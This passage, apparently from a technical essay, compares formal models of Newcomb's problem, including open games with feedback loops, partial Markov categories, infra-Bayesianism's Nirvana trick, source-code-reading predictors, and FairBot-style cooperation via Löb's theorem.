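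A loop of this kind may have several consistent solutions or none, so the model needs a rule for what happens in these cases. Hedges takes the rule from the theory of recursive programs, which may run forever. Every set of possible values gets an extra element, ⊥, which means "no result" and counts as containing less information than any other value. Extra information about a function's input can fill in a missing output but cannot change one already given. If a function outputs "heads" when its input is ⊥, it has done so without using the input, so it must output "heads" for every input.

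Every value starts as ⊥. Each side then repeatedly computes what it can from the other side's latest output until nothing changes. The result is the least fixed point, the solution that contains only the values that the rules force. Hedges hides the intermediate rounds, so only the final values count as the play.

Suppose this rule is applied to a simple move, which is either completely known or completely unknown. Let *f* be the function that takes a player's move around the loop and returns the move the player makes as a result. If *f*(⊥) is ⊥, nothing changes in the first round and the play ends without a result. If *f*(⊥) is a definite move, *f* must return that move for every input. The loop therefore produces a move only if that move doesn't depend on the move fed into it.

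A player now wins if the least fixed point of *y* = σ(*h*(*y*)) maximises *k*. Hedges assumes that players prefer any definite payoff, however low, to no result.

### Two players who both want to move second

Hedges illustrates the theory with matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 receives 1 if the choices match, player 2 receives 1 if they differ, and the loser receives 0. If either move is ⊥, both payoffs are ⊥.

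Each player would like to know the other's choice before moving. Hedges lets each player's move depend on the other's, which he calls "causally absurd". Player 1's strategy σ is a function of player 2's move, and player 2's strategy τ is a function of player 1's. Player 1's move is the least fixed point of *x* = σ(τ(*x*)), and it must maximise player 1's payoff when player 2 replies with τ(*x*). A matching condition applies to player 2. So when a player considers a different move, the opponent's reply may change too.

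| Player 1 | Player 2 | Result | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies player 2 | Always heads | Player 1 wins | Yes |
| Copies player 2 | Always tails | Player 1 wins | Yes |
| Always heads | Does the opposite of player 1 | Player 2 wins | Yes |
| Always tails | Does the opposite of player 1 | Player 2 wins | Yes |
| Always heads | Always tails | Player 2 wins | No |
| Copies player 2 | Does the opposite of player 1 | ⊥ | No |

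In the first row, player 2 chooses heads without waiting, and player 1 then copies her. Player 1 has no reason to change, because heads is the only winning reply to heads. Player 2 loses but can't do better, since player 1 would also copy tails. She could refuse to move, but she prefers a payoff of 0 to no result. In each of the other three equilibria, one player also moves first and the other takes advantage of it.

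The fifth row fails because player 1 would rather switch to tails. This is the ordinary version of the game, in which neither move depends on the other, and it has no equilibrium unless players can randomise.

In the last row, both players try to move second. Player 1 waits for a move to copy and player 2 waits for a move to contradict, so both values stay at ⊥. Either player would prefer to move first and lose, so this is not an equilibrium.

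Hedges gives four equilibria, but there are others. In one, player 2 always chooses heads, and player 1 copies heads but never replies to tails. Player 2 won't switch to tails because the game would then have no result, so failing to answer can act as a threat.

The same rules don't produce cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Without feedback, each twin compares its moves while holding the other's fixed, so both defect. With feedback, the first twin could always cooperate while the second copies it. The first twin then has no reason to defect, because it gets 1000 by cooperating and would get only 1 if it defected and the second twin copied it. But the second twin can get 1001 by defecting, because the first always cooperates. If both twins copy each other, neither moves.

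Mutual cooperation is never an equilibrium in this model. At least one twin has to move without waiting, and if that twin cooperates, the other gains by defecting. This is possible because each twin can change strategy separately, whereas two copies of the same program share one strategy.

### Newcomb's problem with a loop

In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees nothing useful before choosing, so its strategy is just a move. The modeller feeds this move to the predictor, which determines what goes in the opaque box. The prediction starts at ⊥. If the agent takes one box, the prediction becomes "one" in the next round, the box is full, and the agent receives *k*(one) = 1000. If the agent takes both boxes, it receives *k*(both) = 1, so it does better by taking one.

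The diagram can now show the prediction before the move, but the payoffs are the same as in the third context above, which needed no loop. The result also doesn't favor one decision theory over another, because the wire makes the contents of the box an effect of the agent's choice. A causal decision theorist who accepted this model would therefore take one box too.

The loop matters in the transparent variant, where the agent's observation depends on its own move. If the agent takes one box, *h* gives "full", and if it takes both, *h* gives "empty". If the move is still ⊥, the contents must also be ⊥, because a predictor that filled the box before learning the move would have to leave it full whatever the agent did.

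An agent can choose without waiting to look, or it can wait until it sees the contents. If it always gives a definite reply to a definite observation, it has six possible strategies:

| Agent's strategy | Consistent outcomes, ignoring ⊥ | Result of the loop | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxes without waiting | Full, one-boxes | Full, one-boxes | 1000 |
| Two-boxes without waiting | Empty, two-boxes | Empty, two-boxes | 1 |
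| Looks, then one-boxes either way | Full, one-boxes | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| Looks, then two-boxes either way | Empty, two-boxes | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| Looks, then one-boxes only if full | Full, one-boxes; or empty, two-boxes | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| Looks, then one-boxes only if empty | None | ⊥ | ⊥ |

Only the first strategy wins. The third responds the same way to a full box and an empty box, and its only consistent outcome gives the agent 1000. But the agent won't move until it sees the contents, and the predictor won't settle the contents until the agent moves, so they deadlock even though the contents don't affect the agent's choice.

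The predictor in the five-line program avoided this deadlock by showing the agent an imaginary full box and recording its reply. The usual rule for filling the box depends on the agent's strategy, and *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses this rule too. The wire in an open game, however, carries only the agent's actual move.

Under the usual rule, the last agent in the table finds the second box empty, takes only that box and receives 0. The loop can't produce this outcome, because the wire requires the second box to be full whenever the agent takes only that box.

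A modeller could remove the deadlock by treating the agent's whole strategy as its move. Before play began, the agent would choose one reply to a full box and one to an empty box, and the predictor would read the reply to a full box. This is the one-column Cartesian frame for the transparent variant, and it has the same drawback, since the agent determines what is in the box but doesn't see it before choosing.

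### Consistent outcomes that a loop never reaches

Designers of control software face the same problem. *Towards Coq-verified Esterel Semantics and Compiling* (Berry and Rieg, 2019) studies Esterel, a programming language in which all parts of a program react within a single instant. A signal is present during that instant if the program emits it and absent otherwise, so a program can test a signal whose presence depends on the result of the test.

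Three of their examples correspond exactly to agents that look before choosing, if we read "*s* is present" as "the box is full" and "emit *s*" as "take one box":

- `if s then emit s else nothing` has two consistent outcomes. It corresponds to the agent that one-boxes only if the box is full.
- `if s then nothing else emit s` has none. It corresponds to the agent that one-boxes only if the box is empty.
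- `if s then emit s else emit s` has one. It corresponds to the agent that looks and then one-boxes either way.

Requiring only a unique consistent outcome would allow the third program. Berry and Rieg reject it as well, because the presence of *s* would cause its own emission. In the semantics they use, *s* starts at ⊥ (unknown), and testing an unknown signal blocks the program. Both branches emit *s*, but the program has to choose a branch before it can emit anything.

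They are this strict because Esterel programs can be compiled into electronic circuits. The third program becomes a gate that outputs 1 if either input is 1. Its inputs are its own output and the opposite of that output. One of them should always be 1, so logically the gate should output 1. But signals take time to travel, and with some combinations of delays the voltage never settles. Berry and Rieg cite a theorem that the circuits accepted by the stricter rule are exactly those that settle whatever the delays. This supports using least fixed points when a predictor learns about a move through a physical signal.

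Physicists who study time travel use a different rule for similar loops, in which an agent can receive a signal from its own future. *Computational tameness of classical non-causal models* (2016) compares a loop with no fixed point to the grandfather paradox, in which a time traveller prevents his own birth. If a loop has several fixed points, the laws don't determine which one occurs. One way to exclude both cases is to require exactly one fixed point for every way the agents could respond to what they receive.

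*Reversible dynamics with closed time-like curves and freedom of choice* (2020) explains that, for a single agent, this requirement means that the agent must receive a constant, so it can't influence its own past. In the transparent variant, for example, if the contents of the box followed the agent's move, an agent that one-boxes only when the box is empty would have no consistent outcome. The physicists' rule therefore excludes the predictor, at least for a single agent, whereas Hedges's rule allows it but leaves some plays without a result. Loops among three or more agents can satisfy the physicists' requirement without being constant.

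Neither rule captures the predictor that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. That predictor fills the box before the agent looks, provided the agent would one-box on seeing it full. The predictor and the agent don't have to wait for each other, because the predictor bases its prediction on the agent's way of choosing, which exists before the choice.

The loop replaces this logical dependence with a signal from the move itself. The predictor can't fill the box until the agent has moved, so an agent that wants to look inside the box before choosing never gets to choose. A least fixed point is therefore a good model of a predictor that waits for the agent's move, but not of one that predicts the move in advance.

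## Predictors that discard runs in which they were wrong

In an open game with feedback, the predictor has to wait for the agent's move, so the prediction doesn't really come first. Another kind of model puts the prediction first and discards the run if the prediction was wrong. *Monoidal Context Theory* (Román, 2023) uses this kind of model to derive both one-boxing and two-boxing from the same description of Newcomb's problem by changing a single assumption.

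### Three parties exchanging messages

Román describes communication using message theories, in which each party has an ordered list of the typed messages it sends and receives. A modeller can connect a message one party sends to a message of the same type that another receives. The modeller can also interleave the lists in any way that keeps each party's messages in order, or add a relay that receives a message and passes it on, much like the copycat strategy.

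Newcomb's problem has three parties:

- The agent sends its choice.
- The predictor sends a prediction and later receives the agent's choice.
- The stage receives the choice and the prediction, sends the choice to the predictor, and then sends out the payoff.

The predictor's part therefore has two steps. First, it produces a prediction and may store something in a private memory. Then it takes in the memory and the agent's choice and produces nothing. The choice reaches only the second step, so the prediction can't depend on it. Román also proves that connecting parties in these ways never creates a loop, which excludes the feedback that Hedges allows.

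In an ordinary game, Tom can treat Tim and Tony only as a single Opponent. Here all three keep their own lists, but the lists are fixed in advance, and Román acknowledges that the theory cannot yet model choosing between different exchanges or repeating one. The agent sends its choice only once, so this predictor, unlike the five-line program, can't call the agent twice.

### One assumption, two answers

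The predictor's second step takes in the choice and produces nothing. If every process has to be total, meaning that it always finishes, this step is useless because it can only ignore the choice. A partial process may fail, so a partial second step can compare the choice with the remembered prediction and fail if they differ, which discards the run.

Suppose the agent one-boxes with probability *a*, and the predictor predicts one-boxing with probability *p*. Neither receives anything from the other before acting, so the probabilities multiply:

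| Choice | Prediction | Probability | Payoff | Survives the comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | *ap* | 1000 | Yes |
| One | Both | *a*(1 − *p*) | 0 | No |
| Both | One | (1 − *a*)*p* | 1001 | No |
| Both | Both | (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*) | 1 | Yes |

If every process is total, all four rows count, and the expected payoff simplifies to 1000*p* + (1 − *a*). The agent cannot influence *p*, so it does best with *a* = 0, which means two-boxing. Román identifies this as causal decision theory's answer.

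If the predictor's last step can fail, only two rows remain, and the sum is 1000*ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*). Román neglects the second term because the prize in the first is so much larger, and concludes that *a* should be 1, which is the evidential answer, one-boxing.

The shortcut isn't always safe. One-boxing gives 1000*p* and two-boxing gives 1 − *p*, so one-boxing is better only if *p* exceeds 1/1001. If the predictor nearly always expects two-boxing, nearly all of a one-boxer's runs fail, and Román's sum includes each failed run as a payoff of zero.

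Dividing the sum by the probability that a run survives, *ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*), solves this problem. For any *p* strictly between 0 and 1, the result is 1000 when *a* = 1 and 1 when *a* = 0. Other values of *a* give results in between, so one-boxing is best even if its prize is only slightly larger. If *p* is 0, a one-boxing agent has no surviving runs and the division gives 0/0.

### Copying a result and comparing two results

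This calculation is based on the partial Markov categories of Di Lavore and Román. These represent processes as boxes joined by wires, and any value on a wire can be copied or thrown away. Tossing a fair coin once and copying the result gives two heads or two tails, each with probability one half. Tossing it twice gives four combinations, each with probability one quarter. For a deterministic process, which gives the same result every time, copying the result is equivalent to running the process twice.

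An ordinary Markov category contains only total processes. Running a total process and discarding its result is the same as never running it. This is not true of partial processes, because running one may cause a failure. The predictor's last step can therefore matter without producing anything.

Di Lavore and Román also need an equality check, which passes on a value if its two inputs are the same and fails otherwise. For two tosses of a fair coin, the check removes the mixed results and leaves two heads or two tails, each with probability one quarter. *Partial Markov Categories* (Di Lavore, Román and Sobociński, 2025) calls the total remaining probability, here one half, the "validity". Normalising divides by the validity, which here gives the same result as copying one toss.

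But this match depends on the coin being fair. If a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, copying one toss gives two heads with probability 0.9. Tossing the coin twice and discarding the runs in which the tosses differ gives two heads with probability 0.81/0.82, or about 0.988. Discarding mismatches can make two independent processes agree, but the outcomes generally don't have the same probabilities as they would if one process were copied.

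The same distortion appears in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent chooses by tossing a fair coin, and the predictor predicts one-boxing 90 per cent of the time without knowing anything about the agent. The agent then one-boxes in 90 per cent of the surviving runs. The check keeps only the runs in which the agent happened to do what the predictor expected; the predictor has not adapted to the agent. The check treats the prediction and the action alike, so it contains no information about which depends on which.

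Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román (2024), in *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems*, write Newcomb's problem as a short program that picks the prediction and the choice at random and then "observes" that they match. For a predictor that is right only 80 per cent of the time, the check is weaker, and the program keeps four fifths of the matching runs and one fifth of the others. With the payoffs in the table above, one-boxing then averages 800 and two-boxing 201.

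These figures assume that the two predictions are equally likely before the check. If the predictor predicts one-boxing only 10 per cent of the time, then after the same check it is correct for about 31 per cent of one-boxers and 97 per cent of two-boxers. A modeller who wants a particular accuracy therefore has to adjust the check to suit how often the predictor makes each prediction.

### Discarding runs when the box is transparent

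Di Lavore and Román find that evidential decision theory also recommends one-boxing in the transparent variant, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares say it recommends two-boxing. The difference arises because Di Lavore and Román condition on the agent's action but not on what the agent sees. If we also condition on a full box, no two-boxing runs remain, so two-boxing has no average payoff to compare with the 1000 from one-boxing.

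Comparing whole strategies shows a further problem. Suppose the predictor fills the box with probability *p*, and the check requires the agent's actual move to match the prediction. The agent's average payoffs are then:

| Reply if full / if empty | Surviving runs | Validity | Average payoff | Payoff against a perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box / one-box | Box full | *p* | 1000 | 1000 |
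| One-box / two-box | All | 1 | 1 + 999*p* | 1000 |
| Two-box / one-box | None | 0 | Undefined | 0 |
| Two-box / two-box | Box empty | 1 − *p* | 1 | 1 |

This improves on the feedback loop, in which every agent that looked before choosing got stuck, but the two middle rows are still wrong. An agent that one-boxes only when the box is full should always find it full, because the predictor's rule concerns what the agent would do on seeing a full box. When the box is empty, that agent takes both boxes, which matches the prediction, so the check keeps the run. A correct check would have to compare the prediction with what the agent would have done on seeing a full box, which doesn't happen in that run.

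### Two incompatible games

Román's two answers come from different assumptions about failure. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, argue that the wording of the problem already fits two different games. Benford knew William Newcomb, who invented the problem, and reports that Newcomb would have taken only the opaque box.

In the game of a player called Fearful, the predictor controls how likely each prediction is *given* each choice. Fearful controls only the probability of each choice, and should take one box if the predictor is accurate enough. In the game of a player called Realist, the predictor controls only the overall probability of each prediction, and Realist's choice is statistically independent of the prediction. Realist should take both boxes.

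Wolpert and Benford prove that nobody can play both games at once. The main reason is that a prediction independent of the choice is "both" with some probability *q*, whatever the player does. The predictor is then right about two-boxing with probability *q* and about one-boxing with probability 1 − *q*, and these can't both exceed one half. The only exception is a player who always makes the same choice, because the predictor's accuracy about the other choice is then never tested.

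The conflict exists for any accuracy above one half, so Wolpert and Benford call perfect prediction a red herring. The conflict doesn't depend on the payoffs or the timing either. The "predictor" could even announce its answer after the choice. Fearful would then worry that the predictor had seen the choice, while Realist would assume that the choice had stayed hidden and that the predictor could only guess.

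Román's total version is Realist's game. His partial version resembles Fearful's game, but they differ if the agent randomises. In Fearful's game, an agent who tosses a fair coin one-boxes half the time and averages 500.5. In Román's model, the probability of one-boxing depends on both the agent and the predictor. If the predictor predicts one-boxing 90 per cent of the time, the same agent one-boxes in 90 per cent of surviving runs and averages 900.1.

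Wolpert and Benford think their analysis resolves the paradox without appealing to causes. It shows that the paradox's wording is ambiguous, but Realist's game describes causal decision theory poorly. A causal decision theorist can accept that choices and predictions are far from independent and still take both boxes, because the choice doesn't cause the prediction. A joint probability for choices and predictions doesn't express this causal claim.

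### Infinite reward for a wrong prediction

Infra-Bayesianism achieves a similar effect without deleting any runs. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as "Diffractor", introduced it in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) for agents whose world is too complex for them to describe exactly. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy connected this problem with embedded agency. An infra-Bayesian agent considers a set of possible environments and judges each policy by its worst result. Kosoy and Appel call whatever picks the worst environment "Murphy".

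If the set for Newcomb's problem contains one environment with a full box and one with an empty box, the worst case favours two-boxing, as it did in Japaridze's computability logic. Kosoy and Appel's "Nirvana trick" writes a prediction into each environment and gives the agent an infinite reward if it ever contradicts that prediction:

| | Predicted "one", box full | Predicted "both", box empty | Worst case |
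|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 1000 | ∞ | 1000 |
| Two-box | ∞ | 1 | 1 |

Murphy never picks an environment that gives the agent infinite reward if another would give less, so it picks the one that predicts the agent correctly. One-boxing therefore guarantees a higher reward than two-boxing. The scoring rule that let Machine win whenever the prediction was wrong worked the same way.

The trick fails if the agent can randomise. An agent that tosses a coin has some chance of contradicting either prediction, so its expected reward is infinite in both environments. Kosoy and Appel therefore allow only deterministic policies. To choose randomly, an agent has to use a random number generator in its environment, which may be biased or open to inspection. They argue that this suits an embedded agent better than a source of randomness that nothing else can observe.

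The simple version also fails in the transparent variant. Each environment now contains a predicted policy, which gives a reply to a full box and a reply to an empty one. Against an agent that always one-boxes, Murphy can pick the environment whose predicted policy is "two-box if full, one-box if empty". The box is empty, and the agent one-boxes as predicted and receives 0. The prediction about a full box was wrong, but the agent never sees a full box and so never contradicts it. None of the four possible policies guarantees more than 1, and always two-boxing guarantees 1.

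Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that the simple version needs repair. They describe one extension that uses infinite rewards and covers every problem in which the environment depends on the agent's policy, but it introduces "some mathematical ugliness". A tidier alternative gives the maximum ordinary reward forever instead of an infinite reward, but it covers fewer problems. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, a later post in the same series, develops the formal theory.

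One objection is that a modeller who adds an infinite reward only so that Murphy will avoid certain runs could have deleted those runs instead. One of the two later wrote that the trick had started as a "weird hack that happens to work" and now followed naturally from a more elegant version of the mathematics. That makes the reward less arbitrary. But the modeller still has to decide which predicted policy goes with which state of the box, so the trick doesn't explain how the predictor came to be right.

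### What happens to a discarded run

One way to discard a run is to delete its record. Suppose 1000 people one-box and 1000 two-box, and the predictor tosses a fair coin for each of them. On average, the one-boxers receive 500 and the two-boxers receive 501. Someone then deletes the records of everyone the predictor got wrong. In the remaining records, every one-boxer received 1000, every two-boxer received 1, and the predictor was always right. But the deletions didn't change what anyone received, and about 500 two-boxers received 1001. A new player who knows about the deletions should take both boxes.

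The predictor could instead cancel the game whenever it was wrong. If a cancelled game pays nothing, the expected payoff is Román's sum before normalising. If the players repeat the game until the prediction is right, the expected payoff is the normalised sum, a one-boxer needs 1/*p* attempts on average, and the predictor needs no skill. If the players lose nothing by repeating the game, a causal decision theorist would also one-box, because the choice now causes the game to end or start again.

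The predictor in Newcomb's problem differs from both of these because it is right without hiding or cancelling anything. On the most natural reading, the discarded runs never happen. The modeller removes them because the predictor is accurate by assumption, just as someone rules out possibilities after learning a new fact.

However, what follows from a fact can depend on how it came about. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors. A player picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door with no car behind it. Switching to the remaining door then wins with probability two thirds. In a variant called Monty Fall, the host slips and opens a door by accident, and there happens to be no car behind it. Now switching wins only half the time. The player sees the same open door in both cases, but Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román need a different program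 for each. In their program for Newcomb's problem, no mechanism like the host's choice or slip produces the observation that prediction and choice match.

In the smoking lesion problem, a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless and slightly enjoyable. Di Lavore and Román show that evidential decision theory recommends not smoking, because it conditions on the action and smoking is evidence of the gene. Causal decision theory recommends smoking, since abstaining can't remove the gene. Conditioning uses the correlation whether it comes from a gene or from a predictor that has worked out what the agent will do.

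Román claims only that his model moves the debate to a more basic question, which is whether the agent's action may be used to "reason acausally about the predictor". The equality check assumes that it may. It asserts that the prediction and the choice agree but gives no reason for the agreement.

A message theory can also represent an explanation of why a predictor is accurate. We can add a fourth party that sends the same message to the agent and the predictor before either acts. If the agent does what the message says and the predictor predicts that action, the prediction is correct in every run. Every process in this setup is total, so prediction can be perfect without any run failing. Román's total predictor is unreliable because it shares no information with the agent.

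The remaining disagreement is about what to vary when comparing choices. If the shared message changes from "one" to "both", the prediction changes too, and the payoff falls from 1000 to 1. If the message stays at "one" and only the agent's response to it changes, the box stays full and the agent gains 1 by taking both boxes.

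## Predictors that read the agent's source code

Román's model uses an equality check to make the prediction match the choice, but it doesn't explain why they match. Access to the agent's source code could explain the match, since anyone who has the source code of a deterministic program can try to work out what it will do. The five-line predictor doesn't use the source code and only calls the agent. Programming-language theory describes exactly what can be learned about a program by calling it.

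### What a caller can find out

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls two program fragments, *e* and *e′*, observationally equivalent if, for every context *C* and every value *v*, running *C* with *e* inside gives *v* exactly when running *C* with *e′* inside does. In Robin Milner's simpler phrasing, two systems are indistinguishable if "we cannot tell them apart without pulling them apart".

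Suppose a language evaluates sums from left to right, so that `x + y` asks for *x* first and `y + x` asks for *y* first. How alike two addition programs are depends on the level of detail:

| Programs | Same function? | Same strategy? | Same text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x + y` and `(x + y) + 0` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `x + y` and `y + x` | Yes | No | No |

In PCF, the small functional language from the discussion of innocence, no context can distinguish these programs. They all return the same total if both arguments finish, and they all run forever if either argument does.

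A context with a memory cell can distinguish `x + y` from `y + x`. Suppose the cell starts at 0, evaluating *x* sets it to 1 and returns 0, and evaluating *y* returns the cell's contents. Then `x + y` gives 1 and `y + x` gives 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar test that gives each argument a different error message and checks which one appears. Whether two programs are observationally equivalent therefore depends on what the context can do as well as on the programs.

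### Full abstraction

A mathematical model of a language is fully abstract if it gives two programs the same meaning exactly when they are observationally equivalent. Finding such a model for PCF without building it from PCF's own syntax took about two decades.

Earlier models interpreted programs as functions, with ⊥ for "no result", but they included functions that no PCF program computes. Abramsky's example is "parallel or", which returns "true" as soon as either argument is true, even if the other never finishes. A PCF program can't compute this because it has to evaluate one argument first, and it gets stuck if that argument runs forever. Because the models included parallel or, they gave different meanings to some PCF programs that would behave differently only if given parallel or as an input.

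Game semantics removed these extra functions. With innocent, well-bracketed strategies, the model describes exactly the processes that PCF can express, without referring to its syntax. But programs that are observationally equivalent, meaning that no PCF context can distinguish them, can still have different strategies, as `x + y` and `y + x` do. A final step therefore merges strategies that no test can distinguish.

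Ghica reports that some researchers objected to this merging, mostly in conversation and not in print. A theorem by Ralph Loader explains why they couldn't get rid of it. Even in a version of PCF with only truth values and no recursion, no algorithm can determine which functions the programs define. This version has only finitely many functions of each type, so any definition that referred only to the functions themselves would provide such an algorithm. Abramsky concludes that the best anyone can do is describe the processes and then merge them.

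Idealised Algol, which adds local memory to PCF, needs no merging. Its contexts can use a memory cell to detect the order of questions, so differences between strategies become observable.

### A predictor that is not a context

The agents `"one"` and `"one" if 7 - 7 == 0 else "both"` both always take one box, so they are observationally equivalent in PCF or any similar language. If a predictor fills the opaque box only for agents whose source code is shorter than ten characters, calling the world with the first agent gives 1000, and calling it with the second gives 0.

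This predictor can't be part of a context of the language, because that context would distinguish the two agents and they wouldn't be equivalent. Game semantics can't represent it as Opponent either, because both agents have the same strategy and composition depends only on their strategies.

Some predictors treat equivalent agents alike but cannot be written as PCF contexts. For example, a predictor could examine two agents and fill a box as soon as either answers "one", even if the other never answers. No PCF context can do this, because it would require parallel or.

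### Letting programs inspect code

Some versions of the programming language Lisp have procedures called fexprs, which receive their arguments as unevaluated code. Mitchell Wand proved in 1998 that adding fexprs to a basic functional language makes observational equivalence almost useless. *Intensionality, Intensional Recursion, and the Gödel-Löb axiom* (Kavvos 2017) summarises the result as showing that two programs are then equivalent only if they are identical apart from the names of their bound variables. A surrounding program can inspect their code and react to any other difference, so even 0 and 7 − 7 are no longer interchangeable.

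Abramsky notes that programmers usually keep code they run separate from code they treat as data, and consider mixing the two bad practice. He thinks mixing them still deserves study, partly because biological and social mechanisms seem more likely to work with codes than with abstract functions.

Kavvos separates the two uses with types. In his language, Intensional PCF, an ordinary value has a type such as *A*, while □*A* is the type of code for such a value. A program can run code of type □*A* to get a value of type *A*, but it can't recover the code from an ordinary value. Two programs that are equal as values may still differ as code. Wand's theorem doesn't apply because it requires unrestricted access to code.

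Kavvos also allows inspection only of complete programs, with no gaps for later code to fill. Suppose a test checks whether some code consists of one program applied to another. If the code is a placeholder, the answer is "false", but it may become "true" once something fills the placeholder. Without this restriction, the result would depend on whether the test or the substitution happened first. Kavvos proves that, with the restriction, different orders of evaluation can't lead to conflicting results.

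Access to code makes it possible to compute "parallel or". Kavvos's program does this by running its two arguments one step at a time until one of them finishes. A predictor with the agent's code could also run the agent for a million steps and then give up, whereas a predictor that can only call the agent has to wait for an answer that may never come.

Kavvos does not discuss predictors, but his types distinguish two kinds. A world that only calls the agent has type !Choice ⊸ ℕ in linear logic, while a world that can read the agent's code would have type □Choice → ℕ in Intensional PCF. The modeller has to decide which kind of world the agent faces, just as they had to decide earlier whether the agent was single-use or repeatable.

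### Should a problem care how the agent thinks?

The philosopher Schwarz rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, which judges a decision theory by how much its followers earn. In the transparent variant of Newcomb's problem, he considers it rational to take both boxes and irrational to take just one, even though most people who take just one end up with a million.

Even supporters of the standard have to limit it, because a world can reward any way of thinking. *Fair problem class*, a reference article, gives the example of someone who pays agents ten dollars only if they choose X because it comes before Y in the alphabet. The article calls a problem "fair" if payoffs depend only on agents' choices and policies, and not directly on their algorithms. According to a forum discussion, *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem*, Yudkowsky and Soares defend Newcomb's problem as fair because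 the predictor responds only to the decision, not to how the agent reaches it.

Here, a fair problem must treat agents alike if they behave the same way. A world that reads source code may treat such agents differently, but one that only calls the agent cannot, as long as "behaviour" includes everything its calls can detect.

Abramsky restates a theorem by Myhill and Shepherdson about computable procedures that take source code but depend only on what the code does. If program *Q* gives every answer that *P* gives, and perhaps more, then any verdict the procedure returns for *P* must also be its verdict for *Q*. If *P* is an agent that never answers, every agent meets the condition for *Q*, because there are no answers to match. So if a predictor that depends only on what agents do returns a verdict for *P*, it must return the same verdict for every agent.

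No computable predictor can therefore accept every program, always finish, depend only on behaviour, and distinguish one-boxers from two-boxers, which is a form of Rice's theorem. The five-line predictor gets around this by running forever on some programs. A predictor with a limit of a million steps always finishes, but if it leaves the box empty when time runs out, it does so even for a one-boxer that takes two million steps to decide, which is unfair. A modeller can restore fairness by allowing only agents that are certain to answer in time, but the decision problem then restricts the agent's algorithm.

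The forum discussion is about a similar case, "Agent simulates predictor", in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent, so how well it predicts depends on how complicated the agent's algorithm is. One contributor had found three classes of fair problems: single-player games in tree form, programs that can consult a halting oracle, and formulas in the logic of provability. The contributor had not found a class made up of ordinary programs.

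Another objection is that real situations are often unfair in this sense. In one example, a bargaining game, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars, and otherwise neither receives anything. A human who knows only that the other player is a powerful predictor writes 9. The predictor foresees this and writes 1, so its greater ability costs it money. Ruling out such games would exclude many situations in which agents can reason about one another.

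One reply is that repetition can make the agent-simulates-predictor problem fair. If the predictor learns from a long record of earlier rounds, it eventually predicts any agent that follows a consistent policy, whatever its source code. This works for repeated problems, but it doesn't help an agent that faces a limited predictor only once. Fairness is useful for defining problems that one algorithm could solve well, but an embedded agent may still face unfair ones.

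### Cooperation by comparing source code

Access to source code also makes new kinds of cooperation possible. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz proposed "program equilibrium", in which players submit programs that can read each other's text before moving. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit this program:

```
def player(other_source):
    if other_source == my_source:
        return "cooperate"
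    return "defect"
```

Kleene proved that a program can contain a description of its own text, so this one can use `my_source`. If both players submit this program, each receives 1000 with the payoffs used earlier. A player who submits anything else makes the other program defect and receives at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can achieve any feasible payoffs that give each player at least as much as that player could guarantee alone.

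This kind of cooperation is fragile. If one player adds a space or renames a variable, the texts no longer match and both programs defect. Such a program also defects against one that always cooperates.

### Cooperation by proof

In 2014, Mihaly Barasz and co-authors replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Their "FairBot" searches for a proof, in a standard system of arithmetic, that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. In the idealised version, the search has no time limit.

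When two FairBots meet, each seems to have to wait for the other. But they cooperate even if two people wrote them separately and their texts differ. Let *P* be the statement that both cooperate. The argument has five steps:

1. Suppose *P* has a proof. Then there is also a proof that each program cooperates.
2. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and *P* is true.
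3. Steps 1 and 2 use only the source code and basic facts about proofs, so the proof system can reproduce them. It therefore proves "if *P* is provable, then *P*".
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if *P* is provable, then *P*" also proves *P*.
5. A proof of *P* therefore exists, and by steps 1 and 2 both programs cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referring sentence *L*, equivalent to "if *L* is provable, then *P*". Suppose *L* has a proof. The system can then prove "if *L* is provable, then *P*", and it can also check the proof of *L* and so prove that *L* is provable. Together these give a proof of *P*. So if *L* is provable, *P* is provable too, and by the assumption in step 4, *P* is true. This is what *L* states, so the system has proved *L*. Since *L* is provable, *P* follows.

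Kavvos found the same pattern in programming. The type of a program that can use its own code has the form of Löb's theorem, with "code for *A*" in place of "a proof of *A*". But his language also lets programs run code, and a program that does nothing except run its own code never finishes. Provability logic has no general rule for inferring *P* from "*P* is provable", so a proof can't be circular in this way.

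If arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, earning 1000 when it could have earned 1001 by defecting. Barasz and co-authors also describe PrudentBot, which defects in that case to earn the extra 1 but still cooperates with FairBot.

Renaming a variable in the opponent's source code doesn't change FairBot's move, because the same proof still works. But FairBot's move doesn't depend only on the opponent's behaviour. For example, suppose an opponent cooperates exactly if arithmetic is consistent. Assuming that it is, this opponent always cooperates. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects. FairBot treats two opponents alike if it can prove that they behave alike, which is a weaker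 condition than identical source code but a stronger one than identical behaviour.

The outcome also depends on what each program tries to prove. Suppose each program defects if it finds a proof that the other defects, and cooperates otherwise. Replacing "cooperate" with "defect" in the five steps shows that both defect.

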